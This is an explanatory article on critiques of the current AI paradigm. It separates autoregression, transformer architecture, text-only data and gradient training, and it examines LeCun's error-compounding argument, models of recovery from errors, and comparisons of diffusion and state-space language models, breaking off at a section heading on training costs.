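# Critiques of the current AI paradigm and what each is aimed at: next-token prediction, transformers, text-only training and gradient-trained networks

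## What is the current AI paradigm, and which part of it can a critique be aimed at?

Large language models (LLMs) are neural networks that read and write text, and they power chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, that training sets from data. Developers build nearly all LLMs the same way, by training a network design called the transformer to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), a study of the transformer's inner workings, these choices "have remained remarkably consistent across most major models". "The current paradigm" in AI usually means this method plus scaling, the practice of improving models with more parameters, data and computing power.

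Some researchers doubt that the paradigm leads to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Several of them appear in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in Transformer, a news outlet that shares its name with the network design. Yann LeCun, a leading AI scientist at Meta until 2025, said, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs." Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist who now runs the startup Unreasonable Labs, compares an LLM to a net that grows denser with more data and parameters but always has some small holes. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is broader and criticizes current AI architectures in general.

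Each critique targets the property of AI systems that the critic considers the obstacle. Four targets recur: models generate one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, they are transformers, they learn from text alone, and they are neural networks trained by gradient descent. Evidence about one of these properties may be irrelevant to another.

### How a language model learns and writes a sentence

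*The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the line "Mary had a little lamb" to describe training. Software first cuts the text into tokens, and here each of the five words can count as one. The model keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for every token in its vocabulary. These vectors start out random, and training adjusts them until tokens with similar meanings tend to lie close together.

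Next-token prediction is the training objective of guessing the next token from the preceding ones. Given the text "Mary had a little lamb", the model reads "Mary" and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training program compares these probabilities with the actual next token, "had". The model then reads "Mary had" and predicts again, and so on up to "lamb", so five tokens yield four predictions. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer at each step is the token that comes next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines the penalty at each step, called the loss, as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. A model that gives "lamb" a probability of 0.8 incurs a loss of about 0.22, and a model that gives it 0.01 incurs about 4.6.

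Gradient-based training uses this loss to change the network. A procedure known as backpropagation works out, for every weight *w*, how the loss *L* would change if *w* changed slightly. Training then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here η sets the size of the step. The update makes "lamb" slightly more probable after "Mary had a little". Developers repeat the procedure across trillions of tokens, mostly text from the web, plus some more carefully chosen material. Deep learning means gradient-based training of networks with many layers, whatever their design, data or objective.

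The transformer is the part that turns "Mary had a little" into probabilities. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced it for machine translation. Its central operation, attention, lets the vector at each position draw on the vectors at other positions. An earlier draft of the textbook, Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2025), gives the calculation in full. From the vector at each position the network computes a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. The new vector at position *i* is a weighted sum of values:

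$$a_i=\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and *d* is the length of the query and key vectors. At the position of "little", the network can mix in information from "Mary", "had" and "a", with most weight on the words whose keys best match the query. The condition *j* ≤ *i*, called the causal mask, hides later words, because a model that had access to "lamb" during training could copy it instead of learning to predict it. A small network then processes each position separately. A full model stacks from a dozen to a hundred or more of these blocks and uses all of them for each token, however hard the token is to predict.

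A trained model generates text by running the same calculation with its weights fixed. Given "Mary had a little", it produces probabilities for the next token, a sampling rule picks one, the program appends it to the text, and the model starts again on the longer text. Always picking the most probable token gives dull and repetitive prose, so developers usually add some randomness to the choice. A model may also use this loop to write out intermediate reasoning before its answer, which is called chain of thought. During training the model always reads the true text up to each point, but in use it reads what it has written so far, a difference that critics have focused on.

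A system that produces a sequence one element at a time, each conditioned on those before it, is an autoregressive model. The probability it gives to a whole text is a product:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

By the chain rule of probability, any distribution over texts can be written as a product of next-token probabilities. Any limits of autoregressive models therefore come from the network that estimates those probabilities, the objective and data used to train it, or the practice of fixing each token before generating the next.

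All of this describes pretraining, the first of three stages that Jurafsky and Martin distinguish. In the second, developers continue training the model on instructions paired with good responses. In the third, they use reinforcement learning (training by reward) or similar methods to make the model produce answers that people prefer. Transformer reports that developers increasingly add tasks with checkable answers, such as coding and mathematical proofs, and reward the model when its answers pass the check. The phrase "trained to predict the next token" is therefore an incomplete description of a current chatbot, though most of the model's knowledge still comes from pretraining.

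### Four properties that come apart

Gradient-trained networks are the broadest of the four classes and include almost every modern system in the other three. Within this class, developers choose separately how a system generates output, how its network is designed and what data it is trained on. Researchers have built systems that change each of these choices while keeping the other two.

Autoregression is the easiest part of the paradigm to isolate. *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?* (2025) lists it as one of five families of deep generative models, alongside variational autoencoders, normalizing flows, generative adversarial networks and diffusion models. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduces LLaDA, a diffusion language model, which starts from masked or noisy text and refines many positions over several passes. A training example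 might hide "Mary" and "little" in "Mary had a little lamb", and the model would have to predict both at once from the surrounding words. LLaDA is still a transformer, though without the causal mask, and it was trained on 2.3 trillion tokens of text by stochastic gradient descent.

In principle, the transformer can be replaced too. A state-space language model updates a compact internal state as it reads a text, while a transformer looks back over every earlier position. In *Falcon Mamba*, Zuo, Velikanov and colleagues (2024) trained a state-space model without attention on 5.8 trillion tokens. It outscored Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, two transformers of similar size, on a public leaderboard. At the smaller scale of 1.5 billion parameters, a later design in *Mamba-3* (2026) beat transformers by 2.2 percentage points on language tasks. These models still write one token at a time, as standard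 language models do. In *DiffuMamba*, Singh, Ostapenko and colleagues (2025) replaced both the transformer and token-by-token writing with a model that refines masked text using state-space layers. Trained at up to 1.3 billion parameters, it predicted unfamiliar text about as well as a transformer trained on the same data with the same diffusion objective.

Data is a separate matter, because an autoregressive model can be trained on more than text. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes an autoregressive model trained end to end across text, vision and audio. *NextFlow* (2026) presents an autoregressive transformer trained on 6 trillion tokens of interleaved text and images. *Transfusion* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2024) presents a single transformer that predicts the next token for text and uses diffusion for images, so only its text generation is autoregressive.

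The critics' proposals vary in how far they depart from the current paradigm. LeCun favours the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a network that predicts a representation of missing or future input rather than the raw words or pixels. He hopes it will support a world model, a learned model that predicts how an environment changes, including in response to actions. More distant alternatives drop gradient-based training. Evolved networks get their weights or wiring from random variation and selection. Program synthesis searches for an explicit program that fits given examples, with no trained network at its core.

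| System type | Example | Autoregressive? | Transformer? | Text only? | Gradient-trained network? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard language model | Llama, Mistral | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Diffusion language model | LLaDA, by Nie and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| State-space language model | Falcon Mamba, by Zuo and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| State-space diffusion language model | DiffuMamba, by Singh and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Yes |
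| Image-and-text model | *NextFlow* | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| JEPA | V-JEPA 2, from Meta | Not in its basic form | Usually | No | Yes |
| Evolved network | Small game-playing networks | Either | Rarely | Rarely | No |
| Program search | Search over short programs | No | No | No | No |

Most of the table has "yes" in the last column because of how people build these systems today, though logic does not require it. An n-gram model, which predicts the next word by counting how often it followed the previous few words, is autoregressive and learns from text alone, but it contains no neural network. Someone could in principle evolve a transformer's weights instead of training them with gradients. A general claim about gradient-trained networks therefore applies to a transformer only if it was trained with gradients.

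A critic of autoregression may object to the training objective or to the way the finished model writes, and developers can change either. Multi-token prediction trains a model to predict several future tokens from each position, though the model may still write one token at a time. Latent reasoning moves intermediate computation into the model's internal vectors, so the model does some of its work between written tokens.

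### What follows from one class to another

Most arguments about the paradigm use evidence about some systems to draw a conclusion about a larger or smaller group. Let *A* be a class contained in a wider class *B*, as gradient-trained transformers are contained in gradient-trained networks, and let *X* be some ability. Four rules cover inferences about *X* from one class to the other.

- "No *B* can do *X*" entails "no *A* can do *X*". The reverse fails: every transformer could lack an ability that some other network has.
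- If an *A* does *X*, both claims are false, because that system is also a *B*.
- If a *B* outside *A* does *X*, the wider claim is false and the narrower one stands as it did.
- If an *A* fails at *X*, the failure supports the wider claim only if its cause is something that every *B* shares.

People break the last rule most often, because a failure alone doesn't show what caused it. In tests reported in *Mamba-3*, the older state-space model Mamba-2 did no better than random guessing on arithmetic tasks that require a model to keep track of a changing state. Mamba-3, a state-space model trained by gradients in much the same way, solved the tasks almost perfectly. When its developers removed one component, a calculation that rotates the internal state, performance fell back to chance. Mamba-2's failure was therefore due to a missing component, and was not evidence against state-space models,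 neural networks or learning arithmetic from examples.

Experiments of that kind, which change one property and hold the rest fixed, are far more useful in these disputes than comparisons of two finished products. In a similar experiment, Nie and colleagues trained a diffusion model and an autoregressive model at the scale of one billion parameters, using the same architecture and data for both. A gap between those two models has far fewer possible causes than a gap between two commercial chatbots.

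The rules allow fewer conclusions about classes that only partly overlap. Many models are both autoregressive and transformers, but Falcon Mamba is only autoregressive and LLaDA is only a transformer. A proof that no transformer can do *X* therefore doesn't show that no autoregressive model can, or vice versa. If a system in both classes, such as a standard language model, can do *X*, both claims are false. Failures alone can't establish with certainty that no member of a class can do *X*, since an untested member might succeed. A proof can establish this for the systems that satisfy its assumptions.

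### One critique under four findings

Suppose a critic says that "these systems cannot plan". To make this testable, let planning mean ordering thirty errands so that every deadline is met, in at least nine cases out of ten. "These systems" could mean any of the four classes. The table shows how four invented findings would affect each reading.

| Finding | No autoregressive model can plan | No transformer can plan | No model trained on text alone can plan | No gradient-trained network can plan |
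|---|---|---|---|---|
| A standard language model plans | Refuted | Refuted | Refuted | Refuted |
| A diffusion language model plans; standard ones fail | Stands | Refuted | Refuted | Refuted |
| A JEPA built from transformers and trained on video plans; language models of every kind fail | Stands | Refuted | Stands | Refuted |
| A program search plans; every network tested fails | Stands | Stands | Stands | Stands |

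The second row produces the sharpest disagreement, though each side draws a sound conclusion about a different claim. The models that write left to right failed, and one that does not succeeded. A critic who meant autoregression will see this as confirming the criticism, while a defender who took "these systems" to mean neural networks will see it as refuting the criticism.

In the third row, the finding fits two readings because the successful system differs from the failures both in how it predicts and in what it learned from. An autoregressive model trained on text and video would help to tell them apart. If it planned, that would refute the claim about autoregression but not the claim about text. In the fourth row, "stands" means only that the claim about neural networks has not been refuted. If researchers traced the failures to the fixed number of layers a transformer runs before each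 token, that would be good evidence for the claim about transformers but none for the claim about networks that can loop for as long as a problem needs.

Something close to the second row has happened. *Diffusion Language Models* (Bertolani, Bucciarelli and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on Sudoku puzzles without worked examples. Dream, a diffusion language model, solved 75% of them, while the autoregressive Qwen3-8B solved 8%. Being able to revise the whole grid helps in solving Sudoku, so the result fits the complaint that left-to-right generation commits too early. But Qwen3-8B did solve some puzzles, which refutes the claim that no autoregressive model can solve a Sudoku. Dream's developers also built it by converting an existing autoregressive model, Qwen2.5 7B, so some of its ability may come from that model. On each of the seven other benchmarks, one of the two Qwen3 models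 in the comparison came first. The results favour diffusion on Sudoku at this model size, but they are only weak evidence about planning in general.

### "Cannot", "not by scaling alone" and "only inefficiently"

Critiques differ in strength as well as in target. The strongest critiques hold that systems of a certain kind cannot do something at all, so one system of that kind that reliably does it is enough to refute them. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* takes this position on compositional reasoning, the ability to recombine known parts in new ways. It argues that neither scale nor small engineering refinements will fix the failures there.

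LeCun's claim about scaling is weaker and much harder to refute. He says more parameters, data and computing power won't be enough to reach human level if nothing else changes. A model that reached human level after its developers had also added images, reinforcement learning and some new component would not contradict him. Refuting him would take a system that got there by scaling alone, and almost nobody is now running that experiment, since every leading developer changes its methods while it scales. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, thinks existing techniques might scale up to AGI "with some innovation", and puts the chance that one or two big ideas are still missing at about 50%. Whether he and LeCun disagree depends largely on how big an innovation has to be to end the paradigm. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) explicitly defines its subject as transformer-based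 language models trained to predict the next token, then sorts each constraint by whether developers can address it within that paradigm or whether it is a structural gap.

A third kind of claim is that the systems can do a task, but only with far more data, energy or time than it should need. Transformer gives the example of driving. Florida requires learners to spend 50 supervised hours behind the wheel, while the model in Waymo's self-driving cars has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. This is a serious point about gradient-trained networks, but not about LLMs in particular, because Waymo's model is not an LLM. Other complaints about efficiency have narrower targets. Singh and colleagues object that an autoregressive model takes longer in proportion to the length of what it writes, and that the computation for attention grows with the square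 of the length of the text. Either complaint could be right without settling what such models can eventually do. Refuting a claim about efficiency requires comparing how much of a specific resource each method uses, not just showing that a system succeeds, since a method that saves data may waste computing time.

A critique can have one of four targets and one of three strengths, so "this paradigm won't get us there" could mean any of twelve claims. The evidence needed to refute them ranges from a single demonstration to a full accounting of resources.

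### How both sides gain by switching target

Critics have an incentive to collect evidence about a narrow class of systems and draw conclusions about a wider one, because failures of standard language models are common and easy to show, while failures that every gradient-trained network must share are hard to find. A critic who shows that a chatbot mismanages the errands and concludes that deep learning is a dead end has broken the fourth rule. If a diffusion model then manages them, the critic can fall back on the claim about autoregression and say that was the point all along. Critics can also weaken the claim itself, from "cannot" to "not by scaling alone" to "only inefficiently", and appear to have been right each time.

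Defenders can make the reverse mistake. They can answer a claim about language models trained on text by pointing to a system trained on images and with reinforcement learning, which doesn't refute the original claim. They can also use the paradigm's name more broadly. "LLM" once suggested a network that learned only to predict text. People now use it for products that process images and audio and go through long reinforcement learning after pretraining. A prediction that LLMs would stall can look false because the systems improved, or because the term came to cover the additions that the critic had said would be necessary.

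Cao's position shows how hard it can be to separate the parts of the paradigm. He argues that LLMs alone will not produce truly new ideas, because their architecture and weights no longer change after training, and he wants to combine them with a symbolic procedure that manipulates explicit concepts and rules. If a language model that writes and runs its own programs made a discovery, this would not refute Cao, because his claim is about LLMs alone. But if he counted it as a success for symbolic methods, he would have to grant that a gradient-trained transformer wrote the programs.

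## Does generating one token at a time make errors pile up?

Yann LeCun's best-known argument against language models is about autoregression. A model that writes from left to right bases each token on everything it has written so far, including its own mistakes. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides of a lecture at Harvard, pictured every possible sequence of tokens as a tree, with the correct answers as a smaller tree inside it. He called the probability that any one token leaves the smaller tree *e*. An answer of *n* tokens is then correct with probability

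$$P(\text{correct})=(1-e)^n$$

Suppose a model goes wrong on one token in a thousand (*e* = 0.001). It stays within the correct answers for 1,000 tokens about 37% of the time, and for 10,000 tokens about 0.005% of the time. Halving *e* only doubles the length the model can reach with the same chance of success. In a thread on X, reproduced on the Japanese notes page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, LeCun wrote that training and human feedback may reduce *e* but leave the exponential in place. In his slides, he calls the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

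### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that errors are independent, with every token having the same chance of being wrong whatever happened elsewhere in the text. It also assumes that a model never returns to a correct answer after leaving it.

LeCun has acknowledged that his argument assumes errors are independent. In a 2024 interview with Lex Fridman (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*, Lex Fridman Podcast), he called this "a very strong assumption". By September 2025 his slides included the words "assuming independence of errors", according to a report by the marketing news site PPC Land. Fridman asked whether the truth might pull a model back, since most of its training text is presumably accurate. LeCun said no. He argued that developers can train a model on perhaps 80% of the questions people ask, but the remaining prompts are so varied that most are unlike anything in training.

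The assumption that a model can't recover from an error comes from picturing the possible answers as a tree. Once no correct answer begins with the words written so far, no later word can help. Whether a real mistake is like this depends on what counts as a correct answer. Suppose a model writes "7 × 8 = 54. No, it's 56." If a correct answer may contain a slip and its correction, this answer can still be correct, and *e* should count only the errors that the model can't repair. If a correct answer must contain no false statement, the answer was already wrong at "54". The formula can describe either case, but *e* differs greatly between them, so we can't infer much about how often models fail for good from how often they slip.

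### Adding a chance of recovery

A slightly richer model lets a text move both ways between a correct state and a wrong one. At each token, a correct text goes wrong with probability *e*, and a wrong text returns to a correct state with probability *r*. If *s*ₜ is the probability that the text is in a correct state after *t* tokens, then

$$s_{t+1}=(1-e)\,s_t+r\,(1-s_t)$$

This settles where *s* stops changing, at *r*/(*e* + *r*). For a text that starts out correct, the full solution is

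$$s_t=\frac{r}{e+r}+\frac{e}{e+r}\,(1-e-r)^t$$

With *e* = 0.001 and *r* = 0.01, the long-run share of correct states is 0.01/0.011, or about 91%. Setting *r* to zero gives LeCun's formula.

| Length in tokens | No recovery (*r* = 0) | Recovery (*r* = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 94% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 91% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 91% |

Even a recovery rate of 1% per token, at which an error lasts 100 tokens on average, stops the decline entirely. A text of 10,000 tokens would still go wrong about nine times on average, and the chance that it contains no error remains 0.005%. Recovery changes only the chance that the text is in a correct state when it ends.

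So the formula without recovery fits tasks where every token must be correct, such as copying a long cryptographic key, and tasks where an error can't be undone, such as sending a payment or deleting the only copy of a file. Recovery matters when people judge only the final result and something reveals the mistake along the way. For example, a failed test can show a programming model that its code is wrong. A model that gets a date wrong and can't look it up has no such signal, so *r* may be close to zero.

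A more recent complaint from LeCun also concerns irreversible actions. According to Brown University (2026), he said in an April 2026 talk that almost none of today's AI agents can predict the outcomes of their actions. An agent that learns about a mistake only afterwards can recover from a failed test but not from a payment to the wrong account. This complaint doesn't depend on errors being independent, and it would apply just as well to an agent that wrote its commands all at once.

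Dropping the assumption that errors are independent doesn't always help defenders of language models. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) includes a simple model in which each error makes later ones more likely. The failure rate at step *t* is roughly *q*(1 + *c*)ᵗ⁻¹, where *q* is the initial rate and *c* is the strength of the effect. With both at 1%, the failure rate reaches about 2.7% by step 100, so success falls faster than in LeCun's formula. The equation is a way of thinking about the problem, and the paper does not fit these numbers to data. The same caution applies to *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), which starts from a measure of error that later tokens can never reduce and derives how output quality falls with length.

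### Do models recover in practice?

Language models do sometimes correct themselves. In *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, Sawtell-Rickson (2025) gave a small Llama 3 model the false opening "Mark Zuckerberg is the CEO of Apple". The model continued, "Wait, no that's not true", and named Facebook, though on other attempts it carried on with the false claim. This is an anecdote about one model, but it shows that recovery is possible.

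A commenter on the forum post *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”* made a more general version of the point, which *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) attributes to the writer Gwern. A model that reasons step by step can reach a wrong answer, revise it and finish with the right one, so the probability of error can fall as the text gets longer. This refutes the claim that errors can only accumulate, but it doesn't show that models recover often enough to keep up with new errors, which depends on the ratio of *r* to *e*.

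Another commenter in the same discussion gave a reason to expect *r* to be low. A language model learns from text people wrote, then has to continue text it wrote itself. When it makes a mistake that people rarely make, it has seen few examples of what to do next. In an early test, GPT-4 played legal chess for a long stretch, then lost track of the board and suggested three illegal moves. Robots that learn by imitation have the same problem, because recordings of an expert rarely show how to recover from situations the expert never gets into. The standard remedy is to train the system on the situations its own behaviour leads to. Reinforcement learning does something similar by training language models on their own answers, so the objection applies best to pretraining on human text.

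The discussion also includes a mathematical version of the drift argument. If a model differs from human writers by a fixed amount τ per token, a typical text of length *n* becomes less probable as human writing by a factor of about *e*^(−τ*n*), where *e* here is the base of natural logarithms. The reply is that improbable text need not be false or incoherent. Two people with slightly different writing habits would drift apart at the same kind of rate, and both could make sense.

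Measurements of long outputs support part of LeCun's case. In *LongProc*, Ye, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models tasks with a fixed procedure, such as turning a web page into a table or following one-way connections from city to city. The correct outputs were about 500, 2,000 or 8,000 tokens long. Models made more mistakes in the later parts of their outputs, and Llama 3.1 8B's average score fell from 29.7 out of 100 at the shortest length to 20.7 at the middle length and 5.3 at the longest.

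Llama's average nevertheless fell far more slowly than a single exponential would. If 29.7% were its chance of success at 500 tokens, the formula would give under 1% at 2,000 tokens. This is weak evidence against exponential decay, because the average combines easy and hard tasks, and the easy ones can keep the average up at long lengths even if success on each task falls exponentially. The scores are also out of date, since all these models date from early 2025 or before. On tasks that required a perfect trace, a model that noticed and corrected a mistake would still have failed.

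Arbuzov and colleagues have a different explanation for why long texts hold together. They argue that a few key tokens, such as factual claims and logical steps, carry most of the risk, while grammar and context make the others nearly certain. If *k* of *n* tokens are key, then

$$P(\text{correct})\approx(1-e_{\text{key}})^{k}\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

with *e*_non close to zero. How fast reliability falls then depends on how *k* grows. Take a text of 10,000 tokens and a 1% error rate on key tokens, and ignore the others. If *k* grows as the square root of the length, there are 100 key tokens and the text is correct 37% of the time. If *k* levels off at some maximum, reliability stops falling altogether.

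But the main measurement they cite is that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend on distant context. If that share stays the same as texts get longer, the example has 900 key tokens and about a 0.01% chance of being correct, and the chance still falls exponentially with length. Their hopeful conclusions depend on the share shrinking as texts get longer, which they offer as a hypothesis. They acknowledge that nobody has measured all the quantities in their model on a single benchmark.

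They also point out that choosing the most common answer from several attempts raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 17.9 points. Contrary to their view, independent errors could explain this gain. If 40% of attempts reach the right answer and the others scatter among many wrong ones, the right answer is still the most common. The gain shows that wrong answers vary from one attempt to the next, but not that any single attempt recovers from its errors.

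### Checkers, tools and long tasks

A checker can reduce errors far more than a vote. If a model gets each step of a 100-step proof wrong 10% of the time, a proof written in one go is correct about 0.003% of the time. If a program tests each step and the model gets three independent tries, a step fails only once in a thousand times, and the whole proof succeeds about 90% of the time. The chance of success still falls exponentially with the number of steps, but with a much smaller *e*. The gain disappears if the model fails in the same way every time, or if the checker misses the error.

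Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, a post on a Stanford website, proposes a test of whether errors compound. A language model would work with a strict checker such as Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, and researchers would plot its success rate against the length of the task. A steady exponential decline would favour LeCun's formula, while a curve that levels off would favour a formula that allows for recovery from errors. The post reports no results. Miranda suggests that the useful comparison may be between autoregressive systems with and without a checker, rather than between autoregressive systems and other kinds.

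The best-known evidence about long tasks comes from the nonprofit METR, which estimates AI systems' 50% time horizons. A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, that it completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put it at "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers measurements beyond 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

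If the number of tokens grew in line with human working time, LeCun's formula would require *e* to have fallen more than 270-fold in about three years. A fall in *e* may partly explain the longer horizon. In a draft post, *Why Energy-Based Models?*, Miranda (2026) guesses that leading developers reduced *e* with more data, computing power and further training until models could work for as long as users needed. Better recovery from errors would also lengthen the horizon, and METR's figures can't separate the two effects.

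These results refute the claim that a system built around an autoregressive model must fail at long tasks. They are much weaker evidence about a model that writes a long answer on its own, because an agent with tools can run its code, read the error message and try again, and every tool result adds text that the model did not generate. A system could succeed at a 16-hour programming task and still make several false statements in a long answer written from memory. METR's horizons also don't show how a bare model's success changes with the length of its output, since they measure tasks by how long they take humans, not by tokens.

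### Three meanings of "autoregressive"

LeCun's formula is about generation, but critics also use "autoregressive" to mean a way of writing down probabilities or a training objective. Critics object to each for a different reason, and an answer to one objection may not answer the others.

Autoregression can in principle represent any probability distribution over texts, because the chain rule applies to all of them. Training on next-token probabilities also trains on the joint probability of the whole sequence, since the next-token losses for a text add up exactly to the negative logarithm of its joint probability. This contradicts LeCun, who told Fridman that the training doesn't use the joint probability and that it was therefore not obvious why it works.

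The objection that still holds is that some next-token probabilities are very hard to compute. For example, a text might consist of 200 numbers, a target, and a selection of the numbers that adds up to the target. Checking the selection only requires adding it up, but predicting its first number requires knowing which selections work, and no known method always finds this out quickly. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) explains that, in general, an exact next-token probability requires summing over everything that could follow. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible continuations of just ten tokens. An autoregressive model avoids the sum by learning an approximation, which may be poor when the answer depends on a long search.

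The usual alternative is an energy-based model, which gives a whole text a single score and needs no next-token probabilities. But turning scores into probabilities means summing over every possible text, and producing a text typically takes many passes, where an autoregressive model takes one. Miranda argues that the two approaches face the same computational burden but distribute it differently. The objection is also strongest when a model has to answer immediately. If the model first writes out a search for the right selection, the answer becomes easy to predict.

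The objection to the training objective comes from an experiment in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024). Several separate paths, for example four paths of five nodes each, lead out from a start node, and a model has to write down the one that leads to a given goal. Only the first node is hard, because choosing it means tracing the right path back from the goal. The model can then find each later node by looking up what follows the one it has just written.

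During ordinary training, the model always reads the correct nodes up to each point, which is called teacher forcing. It can therefore predict every node after the first by looking up the next link, without learning to find the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its questioner. Once the model predicts the rest of the path this way, training gives it too little signal to learn the first node. To check this, they started a trained model on a wrong path, and it followed that path even though it didn't lead to the goal. Then they trained models without showing them the correct earlier nodes, which removed the shortcut, and these models did learn the first node.

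*The Factorization Curse* (2024) also describes standard next-token training as failing on this task. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) notes that the remedy, training without the correct earlier nodes, did not work consistently, but still presents the result as further evidence that teacher forcing is the problem. The order of writing also matters, because a model that wrote the path backwards from the goal would never face a hard step. The task is tiny and artificial, so it shows that next-token training can fail to teach a model to plan ahead, but not how often this happens with models trained on trillions of tokens of varied text.

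This failure looks different from the one in LeCun's formula, because it comes almost entirely from one early decision rather than from accumulating errors. With four paths, a model that relies on the shortcut would choose the wrong one three times out of four, then follow it without further error. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) adds that such a mistake can set off others, since a wrong first node can occur in use but never appears in training.

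Autoregressive generation fixes each token before producing the next. If a model writes "54" when the answer is 56, it can add "No, it's 56" but can't erase the "54". *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) describes this as the main structural weakness of autoregressive models, because an early error may mislead all the reasoning that follows. It proposes generating text in segments and correcting them, but the underlying model is still autoregressive. Diffusion language models can revise many positions at once, so they are a more thorough test of whether fixing tokens early is the problem.

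LeCun's own proposal would still generate text one token at a time. He told Fridman that a future system should work out and improve its answer in an abstract representation, then pass it to an autoregressive decoder, "which can be very simple", to turn it into text. On that view, the fault in current models is that they start writing before planning what to say.

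## Do diffusion language models do better because they are not autoregressive?

Diffusion language models have so far done better than autoregressive models of similar size on Sudoku but worse on most tests of mathematics, programming and knowledge, and they have needed several times more computing power to train. Their clearest advantage is that they generate text faster.

### How masked diffusion writes a sentence

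Most diffusion language models use masked diffusion, which turns training into a fill-in-the-blanks exercise. For each training text, the program draws a random number *t* between 0 and 1 and hides each token with probability *t*. If *t* is 0.4, "Mary had a little lamb" might become "Mary ___ a little ___". The network reads the whole line, including the words to the right of each blank, and predicts both missing tokens at once. Its loss adds up the penalties for the hidden tokens:

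$$L=\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{hidden}}-\log p(x_i\mid z)$$

Here *z* is the text with its blanks. The blanks fall in different places each time the same line comes up in training. When *t* is close to 1, the network sees almost none of the text, which prepares it for the start of generation, when every position is blank.

To write, the program lays out a row of blanks and runs the network over all of them. Suppose the prompt asks for a nursery rhyme, and the network is most confident about "Mary" in the first position and "lamb" in the last. The program fills in those two tokens. On the next pass the input is "Mary ___ ___ ___ lamb", and the network can predict "a" and "little" with more confidence. A third pass supplies "had". An autoregressive model would need five passes.

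*Latent-DARM* (Berrayana, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) points out that when a diffusion model fills in several blanks in the same pass, it predicts those tokens independently of one another, which can make the text less fluent. For example, if "New York" and "Los Angeles" are equally likely to complete "She flew to ___ ___", a model that picks each word separately will produce "New Angeles" or "Los York" half the time. Filling in one blank per pass avoids the problem but is slower.

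In the basic method a token stays once the program has filled it in, so masked diffusion still commits early. It commits first to the tokens it is most confident about, wherever they are in the text. With one token per pass, the probability of a text is the familiar product in a different order:

$$p(x)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p\left(x_{\sigma_i}\mid x_{\sigma_1},\dots,x_{\sigma_{i-1}}\right)$$

where σᵢ is the position filled at step *i*. An ordinary language model is the special case σᵢ = *i*. In this basic form, then, diffusion tests the order in which a model commits to tokens more than whether it should commit at all.

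Block diffusion falls between autoregression and full diffusion. It divides the text into blocks, writes them from left to right, and fills in each one by diffusion. A block of one token gives an ordinary autoregressive model, and a block as long as the text gives full diffusion. Blocks let the model write texts of any length and, as *BlockGen* (2026) notes, reuse stored calculations for finished blocks. Most large diffusion language models now work this way, often with blocks of 4 to 32 tokens.

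### What a fair test requires

LLaDA and Dream, the two best-known open diffusion models of 2025, are transformers trained on text by gradient-based methods, like standard language models. Comparing the two kinds of model can therefore come close to isolating the effect of the order in which they write tokens. If autoregression were the main obstacle, a diffusion model should do better than an autoregressive one with the same number of parameters, training data and computing power on tasks where the right first token depends on later ones, such as Sudoku and Countdown. In Countdown, a model combines three given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, and a wrong first operation spoils the attempt. A tie on such tasks would count against the critique. Results on factual recall would be weak evidence either way.

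Both models differ in training data, as well as in method, from the autoregressive models that researchers usually compare them with. LLaDA's developers trained its 8 billion parameters from scratch on a private dataset. Dream's developers converted Qwen2.5 7B and trained it on a further 580 billion tokens of open data, about a quarter of what LLaDA used.

### Diffusion costs more to train

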